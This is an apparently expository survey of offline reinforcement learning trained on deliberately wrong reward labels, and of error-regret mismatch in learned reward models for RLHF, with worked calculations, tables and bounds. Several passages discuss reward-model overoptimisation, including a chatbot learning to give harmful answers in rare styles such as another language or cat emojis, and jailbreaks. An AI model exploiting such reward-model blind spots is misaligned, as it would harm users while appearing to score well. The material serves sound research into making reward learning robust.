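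A few referrals may not be enough for the learner to choose referral. Suppose the record for this group contains four referrals, each with the label 1, and 10,000 cases in which the doctor sent the patient home, each with the label 0. With the earlier penalty of 3.2/√n, a referral scores 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and sending the patient home scores −0.03. The learner therefore repeats the doctors' habit of sending these patients home, even though the labels are right. It would choose referral only if the record contained at least ten referrals in total, all with the label 1. The same penalty can put any small group at a disadvantage, since its members have fewer records of every treatment.

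Because relabelling does little to correct social bias, Li and colleagues ask researchers to document how they collected and cleaned a dataset, so that others can judge whether it is fit for training.

Other researchers add explicit fairness conditions. In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) study problems with a single decision. They find that maximising the overall average reward can widen the gaps between groups, so they limit the gap during training. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025) estimates each patient's risk of harm and then aims either for equal access to safe treatments across groups or for a limit on harm within each group. These conditions can change how a learner chooses among treatments that the data cover. If the hospital never referred anyone from a group, it would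 still need new data to find out what a referral would have done for that group.

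## Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

The SafetyGymnasium test used only true rewards, so it did not show what happens when reward labels are wrong. To test this, researchers take a standard dataset, replace its reward labels with useless or misleading ones, train a learner as usual, and score the resulting policy by the true reward.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) were the first to report the effect, in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, while studying how to learn rewards from people's comparisons of recorded behaviour. They needed datasets on which a better reward would lead to a better policy. On many standard datasets, however, setting every reward to zero or to the same constant gave policies about as good as the true rewards did, and sometimes better. They concluded that the quality of the data mattered much more than the reward in these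 cases.

Labels did matter when the data were varied or covered several tasks. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), which describes the same approach, identified the datasets where uninformative labels reduced performance by more than 25%, including two mazes, a traffic-merging task and a running robot that had moved at random. In another example from Shin and colleagues, a robot was recorded moving between random points in a maze, then learned from a person's preferences to circle the maze anticlockwise. No recorded episode shows this behaviour, so the robot could not have learned it without the reward.

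### Zero, random and negated labels

Li and colleagues tested the effect on a larger scale and learned of this work only after submitting their paper. They used three kinds of wrong reward label: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1 at every step, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

Li and colleagues trained five learners on each. ATAC and PSPI have admissibility proofs, IQL and CQL do not, and the decision transformer does not use pessimism. It predicts the next action from the last few steps and a requested return, which they drew from the top tenth of recorded episodes, as ranked by the labels in use.

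Fifteen of the datasets come from D4RL and record three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker (walker2d) and a runner (halfcheetah). Each robot has five datasets:

- "random" comes from an untrained policy;
- "medium" comes from a partly trained policy;
- "medium-replay" contains the episodes recorded while that policy was training;
- "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert episodes;
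- "expert" comes from a fully trained policy.

A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert, although a policy can score above 100.

The other fifteen datasets come from robot-arm tasks in Meta-World. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 10 episodes of a scripted policy and 100 episodes of the same script with random noise added to its actions. They then measured how often the learned policies succeeded with new goals.

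Each result is an average over ten training runs. The study trained about 16,000 agents, including those for the safety tests and the trial runs used to choose settings.

### Robots that can fall

The table gives ATAC's scores on five of the D4RL datasets, with the average recorded episode and the behaviour clone for comparison.

| Dataset | Recorded episodes | Clone | True labels | Zero | Random | Negated |
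|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

A fall ends a hopper episode, so the longest episodes in most hopper datasets are also the best. This length bias is especially strong in hopper-medium, where an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. On that dataset, ATAC scored higher with every kind of wrong reward than with the true reward.

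Episode lengths help explain this. The recorded hopper stayed up for 457 steps on average and the clone for 541. ATAC stayed up for 808 steps with true labels and for at least 997 of a possible 1,000 with wrong ones. With zero labels, it earned about as much true reward per step as the recorded hopper (3.0 against 3.1) but stayed up twice as long. With true labels, it earned more per step (about 3.4) but fell sooner.

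On hopper-random, negating the labels raised ATAC's score from 5.6 to 30.5 because the hopper learned to stay upright, which earns true reward even without forward movement. The true reward is 1 for every upright step, plus forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort, so standing still for 1,000 steps scores about 31 on the D4RL scale. With negated labels, the hopper stayed up for 959 steps and earned almost exactly 1 per step, so on average it hardly moved forward. With true labels, it moved forward but fell after 79 steps.

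On hopper-medium-replay, standing still scores poorly. With negated labels, PSPI stayed upright for all 1,000 steps but scored 31.0, compared with 101.4 with true labels. ATAC stayed upright for 910 steps on average, but its score roughly halved, as noted earlier. The data come from policies at many stages of training, so they contain many ways of staying upright, and the labels determine which one the learner chooses. The survival instinct worked almost perfectly here, but the dataset had little positive bias, so staying upright did not ensure a high score.

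### A robot that cannot fall

Every halfcheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so these datasets have no length bias. On halfcheetah-medium, ATAC scored 51.2 with true reward labels. With wrong labels it scored between 41.4 and 43.1, about as well as behavior cloning, which only imitates the data and scored 42.2.

Imitation is good enough when the data come from an expert. On halfcheetah-expert, wrong labels lowered ATAC's score by at most 1.6 points. On walker2d-expert, all five learners scored above 100 with every kind of label. These results fit the theorem for expert data, even though the experts in D4RL are only nearly optimal.

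Mixing expert and mediocre data removes this protection. With negated rewards on halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC scored 41.0, far below behaviour cloning's 67.9 and close to the medium episodes' average of 40.7. Negated rewards penalise speed, so ATAC apparently learned the slower of the two recorded ways of running.

The other two robots show the same pattern. With negated labels, adding expert episodes to the medium data changed ATAC's score from 91.5 to 90.4 for the hopper and left it at 72.7 for the walker. These labels did not favor the expert episodes over the others.

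When every reward label is set to zero, all policies that stay within the data are equally good under those labels, so the result depends on how the algorithm breaks the tie. On halfcheetah-medium-expert with zero rewards, ATAC scored 46.4 and CQL scored 81.2, higher than the 75.2 CQL scored with the true rewards.

### Robot arms

On the Meta-World tasks, the reward labels made little difference to the two provably pessimistic learners. The table shows success rates averaged over the 15 tasks. The behaviour clone, which uses no reward labels, averaged 71%.

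| Learner | True labels | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73% | 72% | 71% |
| PSPI | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| IQL | 69% | 70% | 56% |
| CQL | 48% | 43% | 42% |
| Decision transformer | 59% | 59% | 60% |

Even with negated reward labels, a fully pessimistic learner should value success above failure in these tasks. The true reward lies between −1 and 0 at each step, so its negation lies between 0 and 1, and an arm that fails for 500 steps can collect more than one that finishes quickly. With the discount factor of 0.998 used here, the failing arm can collect up to 316. But its record stops after those 500 steps, and the learner assigns the missing future a floor value of −1,000, which discounting reduces to about −368. The failing arm's total is therefore about −52 at best. A successful episode ends with a terminal mark, so the learner does not add the floor value, and the episode scores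 at least 0.

The averages are still weak evidence for the survival instinct, because even with true labels no learner beat the clone by more than about two points. The noise in the recorded actions averages to zero, so a clone that learns the average action may roughly recover the original script. Individual tasks are more informative. In peg insertion, the clone succeeded 58% of the time and ATAC with negated labels 92%, so ATAC had learned something that imitation alone did not provide. In picking an object from a bin, however, the clone succeeded 72% of the time and ATAC only 41%, even with true labels.

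### A score for data bias

Li and colleagues turned these comparisons into an empirical score for positive data bias. Let J⋆ be an estimate of the best possible return, and let J_zero, J_rand and J_neg be the true returns of policies trained with the three kinds of wrong label. The score is

J⋆ / (J⋆ − min(J_zero, J_rand, J_neg)),

or infinity if the worst of the three policies reaches J⋆. The denominator is an estimate of ε.

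Setting J⋆ = 100 for D4RL gives an estimated bias of 100/(100 − 91.5) ≈ 11.8 on hopper-medium, where ATAC's lowest score with wrong labels is 91.5. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the lowest score is 41.0, so the estimate is 100/(100 − 41.0) ≈ 1.7. On hopper-expert and walker2d-expert, even the worst policy scores above 100, so the estimated bias is infinite.

The score depends on the learner as well as the data. PSPI gives a score of 8.6 for hopper-medium, while CQL gives 1.6. A learner that fails for technical reasons makes the data look less biased than they are.

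A score can also be low when correct labels would not help, because it measures distance from the best possible return and is low whenever the data are too poor to produce a good policy. On hopper-random, the score is only 1.2, although ATAC did better with wrong labels than with true ones.

### Settings chosen with the true reward

The researchers used the true reward to choose each learner's settings, although the learners had no access to it in the wrong-label runs. For each dataset and kind of label, they tried up to four settings of every learner except the decision transformer and kept the one with the best true score. They then trained ten new agents with that setting, so the published scores do not include lucky trial runs. This made a difference on hopper-medium-expert with random labels, where PSPI averaged 101.1 in two trial runs but 58.8 in the final ten.

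Li and colleagues still chose settings using information that a designer with unreliable labels would not have. For ATAC, they tuned β, the weight on agreement with the recorded labels and transitions. The best value was the smallest available (0.1) on 4 of the 15 D4RL datasets with true labels and on 11 with negated labels. So ATAC often did best when it gave little weight to the false labels.

The results therefore show that a suitable setting often exists, but not that someone without the true reward would find it. A designer who distrusts the labels might choose a small β, but Li and colleagues did not report how ATAC performs with the same β for all labels. The decision transformer needed no tuning and was mostly insensitive to the labels, but it doesn't use pessimism, so its results can't be used to test the survival-instinct explanation.

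### Deleted falls

In the wrong-label runs on the hopper and walker, Li and colleagues changed the labels and also deleted the falls from the data, so these runs differ from the ordinary runs in two ways. Their runs with true labels and no falls separate the effects of the two changes.

| Learner and dataset | True labels, falls kept | True labels, falls deleted | Zero labels, falls deleted | Negated labels, falls deleted |
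|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, hopper-random | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| ATAC, hopper-medium-replay | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| CQL, walker2d-medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| IQL, hopper-expert | 110.3 | 24.3 | 66.7 | 48.5 |

For ATAC on hopper-medium-replay, deleting the falls made almost no difference, so the wrong labels caused the loss. Li and colleagues report that ATAC and PSPI perform similarly with and without the falls, but hopper-random is an exception. Deleting the falls there gives ATAC 13.2 of its 24.9 points of improvement even with true labels.

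CQL's score on walker2d-medium drops from 81.4 to 2.0 with zero labels. Deleting the falls from the data accounts for the whole loss, because CQL does just as badly with the true labels once the falls are missing. The drop therefore does not show that CQL is extremely sensitive to the reward. A larger network raised the score with zero labels only to 5.0. Similarly, IQL's poor results on hopper-expert do not contradict the theorem for expert data, because IQL did even worse with true labels and no falls.

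These comparisons are therefore poor evidence about how sensitive CQL and IQL are to wrong rewards. Halfcheetah gives a cleaner test because its data contain no falls to delete. On the medium-expert data, negating the reward labels reduced CQL's score from 75.2 to 42.4 and IQL's from 94.8 to 37.9.

### The mark for success

The positive bias in the Meta-World data depends on the terminal mark that Li and colleagues added for success. This mark identifies the successful episodes for the learner, even when all the reward labels are wrong.

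The Meta-World results show that a simple mark for success can sometimes replace a carefully designed reward, but they do not establish that ordinary robot-arm recordings already have a positive bias. Li and colleagues did not repeat the experiment without the mark, so its contribution is unknown.

A later study, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found much greater sensitivity to labels in the same benchmark. It used recordings from agents that were still learning, and stopped collecting them when the agents succeeded about half the time. The table compares IQL's success rates on two tasks that appear in both studies.

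| Task and data | True labels | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, noisy script | 93% | 84% | 52% |
| Open a drawer, agents in training | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| Close a box, noisy script | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| Close a box, agents in training | 93% | 1% | 0% |

Agents in training try many things that do not work, so a policy can stay within their recorded data in many ways and still fail. The noisy script, by contrast, always aims at the goal. This difference alone could explain the results, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the success mark.

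### Later uses of the test

The listwise study ran this comparison to screen its new datasets. On each of the eight tasks with data recorded from agents in training, IQL succeeded at least 56% of the time with true labels and at most 26% with zero labels.

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* tested wrong labels as a safety check on an insulin controller for simulated patients. As described earlier, performance fell significantly only when all the labels were negated. The controller's design is another reason for this robustness, besides pessimism and favourable data. The system first learns a policy from a standard medical measure of risk, then adjusts it to match a patient's goals, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The experiment corrupted only the labels for the patient's goals, so the penalty still pulled the controller towards a policy learned from a reasonable reward.

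The study also kept all the learning settings fixed except the one that controls the strength of the patient's preferences, because trying out settings on a real patient could be dangerous.

Another of its experiments shows how the data can limit what even well-chosen labels achieve. The labels rewarded extra insulin in the two hours before meals, but the controller increased the dose after meals instead. The researchers suggest that the data contained too little variation in doses before meals. Recorded doses varied about twice as much after meals, which gave the learner more alternatives.

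### Random rewards in language models

Wrong rewards have also improved language models. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews competing explanations for the gains and considers the question open. One explanation is that the training algorithm's limit on the size of each update strengthens the model's existing habits, such as reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that, when rewards are random, this limit mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that wrong rewards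 trigger the retrieval of memorised answers. In support of this view, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave steady gains on newly generated calculations. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) instead uses random rewards to measure abilities that a model already has but does not reliably use. Li and colleagues' theorem does not cover any of these results, because the models generate new answers as they train. Their training has no fixed dataset and no pessimism about what lies outside one, so any protection from wrong rewards has to come from what the model learned before.

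## When a small reward error on the data still allows a large loss

Many systems learn their reward from data and then maximise it without pessimism. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to score highly on that model. They often judge the reward model by its performance on a fixed test set. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows when a small average error on the data guarantees a good policy.

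### Safe and unsafe data distributions

In this framework, the data serve only to fit the reward model r̂. The optimiser then finds the best policy for r̂ in the real environment, where it can go anywhere. The expected error of r̂ is its average distance from the true reward on the data, as a share of the range of true rewards. The framework assumes a limit ξ on this error:

E_μ |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| / (max r − min r) ≤ ξ.

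Normalised regret is regret divided by the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so it is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. A data distribution is safe for a given error limit ξ and regret limit L if every policy that is optimal for some reward model within the error limit has normalised regret below L. A single bad reward model therefore makes the distribution unsafe. Fluri and colleagues call the combination of low error and high regret an error-regret mismatch.

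The narrow dataset is unsafe no matter how small ξ is. A reward model can match the true reward on all 160 recorded steps and still assign a reward of 3 to the unrecorded step at B1. "Right" then scores 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 and "left" scores 3, so the optimiser chooses "right", which has a normalised regret of 1.

On the wide dataset, every mistake adds to the error. "Left" is ahead by 2, and the way to reverse the choice with the least expected error is to underrate one of the good steps by just over 2. Each good step makes up a tenth of the data, so the expected error is just over 0.2. Overrating a step on the right-hand path would produce a larger expected error, because each of those steps makes up 23.3% of the data. The wide dataset is therefore safe for any ξ below 0.2.

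### How small the error has to be

If the data distribution gives every state-action pair a positive probability, then for every L above 0 there is some ξ above 0 for which it is safe. Lukas Fluri, the paper's first author, gives a sufficient size in a summary with the same title:

ξ < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J_r / range of r) · min μ(s, a) · L,

where the range of J_r is the best possible return minus the worst.

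A short proof starts from the fact that the learned policy π̂ scores at least as high as π⋆ under r̂. Its true regret is therefore at most

1/(1 − γ) · Σ (d^π⋆ − d^π̂)(r − r̂),

summed over all state-action pairs. No occupancy exceeds 1, so the sum is at most the total of |r − r̂| over all pairs. The data limit this total, because an error at a pair with frequency μ adds μ|r − r̂| to the average. The total is then at most ξ · (range of r) / min μ. Dividing the resulting bound on regret by the range of J_r shows that the normalised regret is below L. This argument does not even need the √2, and Fluri and colleagues show that their bound is tight up to that factor.

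For the wide dataset, with 3 steps in place of 1/(1 − γ) and L = 1, the formula guarantees safety for ξ below 0.047. This bound is conservative, since the true threshold is 0.2.

The requirement soon becomes impractical in larger problems. With 10,000 state-action pairs, even perfectly even data have a minimum frequency of 0.0001. For L = 0.1, the formula then requires an expected error below about seven millionths of the reward range, even when the range of returns is as large as it can be. Real data are much less even, which makes the requirement stricter because it depends on the rarest pair.

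### Bad policies that the data rarely visit

Suppose a developer instead fixes the error limit in advance. A data distribution is then unsafe if some policy has normalised regret of at least L and the pairs it visits make up less than ξ of the data.

To prove this, let r̂ equal the true reward everywhere except on the pairs that the bad policy visits, where r̂ equals the highest true reward. Then r̂ is wrong on less than ξ of the data, and by at most the full reward range, so its expected error is below ξ. Under r̂, the bad policy earns the maximum reward at every step, so no policy has a higher return. Because r̂ never leaves the true reward range, capping a reward model's outputs to that range does not make the distribution safe.

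Lukas Fluri illustrates the problem with a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some of these styles will be very rare in the training data, so the reward model can rate harmful answers in one of them highly with almost no increase in its training error. The chatbot may then learn to give harmful answers in that style.

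No data distribution is safe if at least 1/ξ policies have a normalised regret of at least L and no two of them share a state-action pair. Their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one share is no larger than ξ. For ξ = 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough. Collecting more examples of one policy's behaviour only reduces the share of the others.

Fluri and colleagues show that expected error bounds many common training objectives from above, including those based on comparisons, so the negative results also hold when error is measured by those objectives.

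### The exact boundary

For the wide dataset, these two results do not show whether reward errors between 0.047 and 0.7 are safe. The formula guarantees safety below 0.047, and the negative result proves danger only above 0.7, the share of the data on the right-hand path.

For optimisers without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues closed the gap. For every decision process and every L there is a matrix M such that the data distribution, written as a vector, is safe exactly when every entry of Mμ exceeds ξ times the range of r. In the five-state problem this comes down to six conditions, one for each state-action pair:

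2μ(s, a) > ξ.

The factor is 2 because changing any one reward by 2 makes the two paths equally good. The best dataset therefore contains all six pairs equally often, so it consists of complete episodes, half going left and half going right. It is safe for ξ below 1/3, and no dataset is safe for ξ above 1/3.

Because the conditions are linear, any mixture of two safe distributions is also safe. Mixing does not always preserve positive data bias, as the earlier example of episodes mixed from two policies showed.

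The matrix depends on the true reward, the transitions and the set of bad deterministic policies. A developer who knew all of this would not need a reward model, so the matrix is useful for theory and toy problems but not for checking a real dataset.

### Keeping the policy close to a reference

RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the trained model close to a reference policy, normally the model before RLHF. The optimiser maximises J_r̂(π) − λω(π), where ω is smallest at the reference policy and λ sets the penalty's strength. Usually ω is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's answers.

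A weaker form of the positive result still holds. Suppose the data distribution gives every pair a positive probability, and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true reward. Then some error bound ξ > 0 guarantees that the learned policy has lower regret than the reference policy. With a perfect reward model, the learned policy must earn more true reward than the reference, because its penalty is at least as large and its overall score is higher. This remains true when the reward error is small enough. The theorem does not guarantee regret below an arbitrary L, since a strong penalty can keep the policy far from the best one even when the reward is correct.

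The negative result also holds with the penalty. The data distribution is unsafe if a deterministic policy with the worst possible return visits only pairs that together make up at most ξ/(1 + C) of the data. The finite constant C depends on the decision process, the policy, L and the penalty. This condition requires the bad behaviour to be rarer than before, but a data distribution can still meet it.

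A separate theorem covers RLHF with a reward model trained on comparisons and a KL penalty. It treats each prompt as a problem in which the policy takes one action, the answer, and assumes that the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability. The data are unsafe if every prompt has an answer that the reference policy produces rarely enough and whose true reward is below (1 − L) times the prompt's highest reward plus L times its lowest. This holds for any mix of prompts. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet these conditions, because such models concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

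A small calculation shows why the KL penalty does not prevent the problem. Suppose a prompt has two answers, a refusal with a true reward of 1 and a harmful answer with a true reward of 0, and the reference policy gives the harmful one with probability p = 0.000001. The best policy under the penalty makes each answer's probability proportional to

π_ref(a) · exp(r̂(a)/λ).

With λ = 1 and a correct reward for the refusal, the harmful answer reaches a probability of one half if the reward model assigns it a reward of 1 + ln(1/p), or about 14.8. The expected error is then 0.000015. Without the penalty, a reward just above 1 would be enough, so the penalty makes the necessary error about 15 times larger. But as p falls, the necessary reward grows only with ln(1/p), while the answer's weight in the expected error shrinks in proportion to p. If the answer is a thousand times rarer, the necessary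 reward is 21.7, and the expected error falls to about 0.00000002.

Capping the reward model's outputs helps in this example. If no answer can score above 1, the harmful answer can at most tie with the refusal, and the penalty then keeps the harmful answer's probability at one in a million. The protection is weaker if good answers score well below the cap and λ is small.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the same weakness in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by looking at how rewards are distributed under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose a share 1/x² of the reference policy's answers get a reward above x, so that one in a trillion scores above a million. A policy that raises this share to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of less than 0.0002.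 If those scores are errors, the new policy is no better than the reference. They proved that whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit.

### The same data with a different optimiser

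Maximising a learned reward requires data wherever the optimiser might go, whereas a pessimistic learner can do better when some data are missing. The table compares the two approaches on four datasets from the five-state problem. The middle column gives the largest true regret that a sufficiently pessimistic learner can have with unlimited data, across all possible labels between −1 and 1.

| Recorded episodes | Pessimistic learner: largest regret | Reward-model optimiser: safe if the expected error is below |
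|---|---|---|
| All go left | 0 | Never safe |
| Narrow dataset | 0 | Never safe |
| Wide dataset (30 left, 70 right) | 2 | 0.2 |
| 50 left and 50 right, all complete | 2 | 0.33 |

The ranking of the datasets is reversed between the columns, but the columns involve different kinds of reward error. The pessimistic learner is given labels that may be completely wrong on the data, while the reward model is nearly right on average on the data but may be completely wrong elsewhere.

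To isolate the effect of the optimiser, we can keep the narrow dataset and the reward model that gives 3 to the step at B1. An ordinary optimiser uses that 3 and goes right. A pessimistic learner gives that step a low value instead. Because the model is correct on the recorded steps, any penalty on the step at B1, however small, makes the learner go left.

Pessimism gives no such protection on the wide dataset. If the model underrates G1 by just over 2, both learners go right, because every step of the right-hand path is in the data.

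*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) compares two ways to choose a policy using the same reward model, fitted to comparisons by maximum likelihood. Choosing the answers with the highest estimated reward provably fails on some problems, while using a pessimistic version of the estimate gives a good policy under the same coverage assumption.

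Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed a method that samples N answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. A larger N optimises the estimated reward more strongly. If one in a thousand sampled answers is badly overrated, the chance of getting at least one such answer is about 1% with 10 samples and 63% with 1,000. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, increasing N first raised accuracy and then lowered it. A pessimistic algorithm using the same reward model did not show this decline.

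### How realistic is the worst reward model?

A data distribution counts as unsafe if low reward error on it does not rule out a large loss, however unlikely training is to produce the harmful reward model. Lukas Fluri defends ignoring that likelihood as the only assumption the team could work with, because the analysis treats both the reward learner and the optimiser as black boxes. Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case, and leaves open whether these failures cause the errors seen in practice. The summary suggests the failures as one possible explanation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to misbehave, and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

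The theorem for RLHF answers only part of the worry about black boxes, although Fluri argues that it answers the worry, at least for the basic method. The theorem takes account of the comparisons and the KL penalty, but it still allows any reward function that fits the data well enough. It therefore doesn't reflect that a neural network that rates harmful answers low in English and French may well do the same in Italian. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) instead analyses a particular kind of network and judges it by the true reward of the policy it leads to.

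Measurements of a real reward model give some reassurance. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a small Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that Starling overrates. The best text they found scored 2.2, but the chat model would produce it with a probability of about e^−1340. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and result in a large KL divergence of 13.35. It would take a reward advantage of about 1,340λ to make it half of all answers, by the formula above. These results cover only one model and one search method, though, and it would take a much smaller advantage to do the same for a harmful answer that is merely uncommon.

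The optimiser may also stop long before it finds the worst answer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient, the usual training method for language models, which adjusts a policy in small steps towards higher reward. They compared training on a true and a faulty reward that differ only on a set of initially improbable answers. Up to a training time T, the two policies stay within a distance δ of each other (in total variation) if the initial probability of that set is at most

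2δ / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest reward error and B is the largest length of the vectors that describe the answers. An answer with low probability has little influence on each step, so its probability grows slowly at first.

This does not contradict Fluri and colleagues, who assume that the optimiser has finished. The protection weakens quickly with longer training. For δ = 0.01 and Δ = B = 1, the total probability of the faulty answers can be at most about one in a million if T = 1, and about 4 in 100 billion if T = 2. The proof covers a simple policy with one prompt and exact gradients.

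Experiments show milder mismatches between error and regret. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the others as imperfect copies. A copy's accuracy at ranking answers predicted the quality of the resulting policy fairly well when the optimiser chose the best of several samples (a rank correlation of 0.75), but less well for PPO, a policy-gradient method that they ran without a KL penalty (0.61). Copies with similar accuracy could lead to policies with quite different regret.

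Some of that variation may have a cause other than missing data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even an accurate reward model can make training very slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to the answers the policy currently produces.

One remedy is to update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it at intervals, giving more weight to comparisons of answers that the current policy favours. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method requires the probability that the original policy would produce each answer in the comparisons. Reweighting cannot add missing comparisons, so if nobody rated a harmful answer in a particular style, the retrained model's reward for such an answer is still a guess.

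## Learning a reward from a class that misses the true one

The quality of that guess depends on the class of candidate rewards that training chooses from. If every candidate ignores an answer's style, for example, ratings of answers in one style also determine the rewards of the same answers in every other style. But if the class is too narrow to include the true reward, training returns a wrong reward no matter how many labels it gets.

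### Fitting a reward to ratings or comparisons

The theory is simplest in a one-step setting. A prompt x arrives, the policy gives one answer a, and the episode ends. The recorded answers come from a reference policy that gives answer a with probability π_ref(a | x).

If people rated the answers, the usual method is least squares, which picks the candidate r̂ with the smallest average squared difference from the ratings. If people compared answers, the usual model is that of Bradley and Terry, in which a person prefers a to b with probability

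1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))).

An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. Training picks the candidate reward that makes the recorded choices most likely. Comparisons show only differences in reward, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward on a prompt changes none of these probabilities. It also doesn't change which answer is best.

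A reward class is realizable if it contains the true reward. In that case, the fitted candidate's average error on the data distribution shrinks to zero as the data grow. If the data are comparisons, this holds only up to shifts in the reward that comparisons cannot detect. A small error on the data does not by itself guarantee a good policy.

### From error on the data to regret

Let e(x, a) = r̂(x, a) − r(x, a) be the error of the learned reward, and let m be its root mean square on the data, so that m² is the mean squared error. A policy π that always gives the answer π(x) has an average error on its own answers of

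E_x[e(x, π(x))] = E_data[ w(x, a) · e(x, a) ],

where the weight w is 1/π_ref(a | x) if the recorded answer is the policy's own and 0 otherwise. The weight makes up for how rarely the data contain that answer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The mean square of w is

C̄(π) = E_x[ 1 / π_ref(π(x) | x) ],

so the policy's average error is at most √C̄(π) · m. This coefficient is an average over prompts, whereas the earlier C(π) was a maximum. If the policy's answer makes up 1% of the recorded answers to every prompt, C̄ is 100 and the error can be ten times as large as on the data.

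*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sharpens this slightly, replacing C̄ with C̄ − 1, by first subtracting each prompt's average error. This works because only differences between answers to the same prompt affect the choice.

A greedy learner gives the answer that r̂ rates highest. Its regret splits into the same three brackets as before, and the middle one cannot be positive because the learned policy is the best under r̂. What remains is the error on the best policy's answers and the error on the learner's own. Nobody knows the learner's answers in advance, so the bound must cover every answer that some candidate ranks first. With C_all as the average, over prompts, of the largest 1/π_ref among those answers, the regret is at most

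2 √(C_all − 1) · m.

A pessimistic learner instead maximises the average of r̂(x, π(x)) minus a penalty of m √(C̄(π) − 1). As with the earlier pessimistic rule, the loss is at most the amount by which this score understates the best policy, which gives

2 √(C⋆ − 1) · m,

where C⋆ is the coefficient of the best policy alone.

### The part of the error that more data cannot remove

If the class misses the true reward, m no longer shrinks to zero. The approximation error ε_app is the smallest mean squared error that any candidate achieves on the data distribution. Suppose the class has K candidates with values between −F and F, the ratings lie between −R_max and R_max with noise of variance σ², and the data contain N ratings spread evenly over N_x prompts. Lee and colleagues prove that least squares then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

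m² ≤ 2ε_app + ( (22F² + 4F·R_max)/N_x + 18σ²/N ) · log(K/δ).

(The theorem as printed divides 2ε_app by the number of prompts, but the proof does not.) More data reduce the second term, which is the sampling error, but not the first.

The table gives limits on regret for 1,000 candidates, ratings of 0 or 1, four rated answers per prompt and 95% confidence. The best candidate's typical error is set to 0.01, or 1% of the reward scale, so ε_app = 0.0001. Regret itself cannot exceed 1.

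| Prompts | Class contains the truth, coverage 101 | ε_app = 0.0001, coverage 101 | ε_app = 0.0001, coverage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 0.107 |
| 1 million | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.043 |
| 10 million | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.28 | 0.028 |

With a coefficient of 101, a 1% error in the reward allows a loss of 28% of the scale, even with unlimited data. The same dataset can give the greedy learner a coefficient of 101 and the pessimistic learner a coefficient of 2. This happens if the best answer makes up half the record but some candidate favours an answer that makes up about 1% of it.

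### Pessimism needs to know how wrong the class is

The pessimistic learner has a better coefficient, but it needs the value of m to set its penalty. It can work out the sampling error from the sizes of the dataset and the class, but not ε_app, which depends on the true reward.

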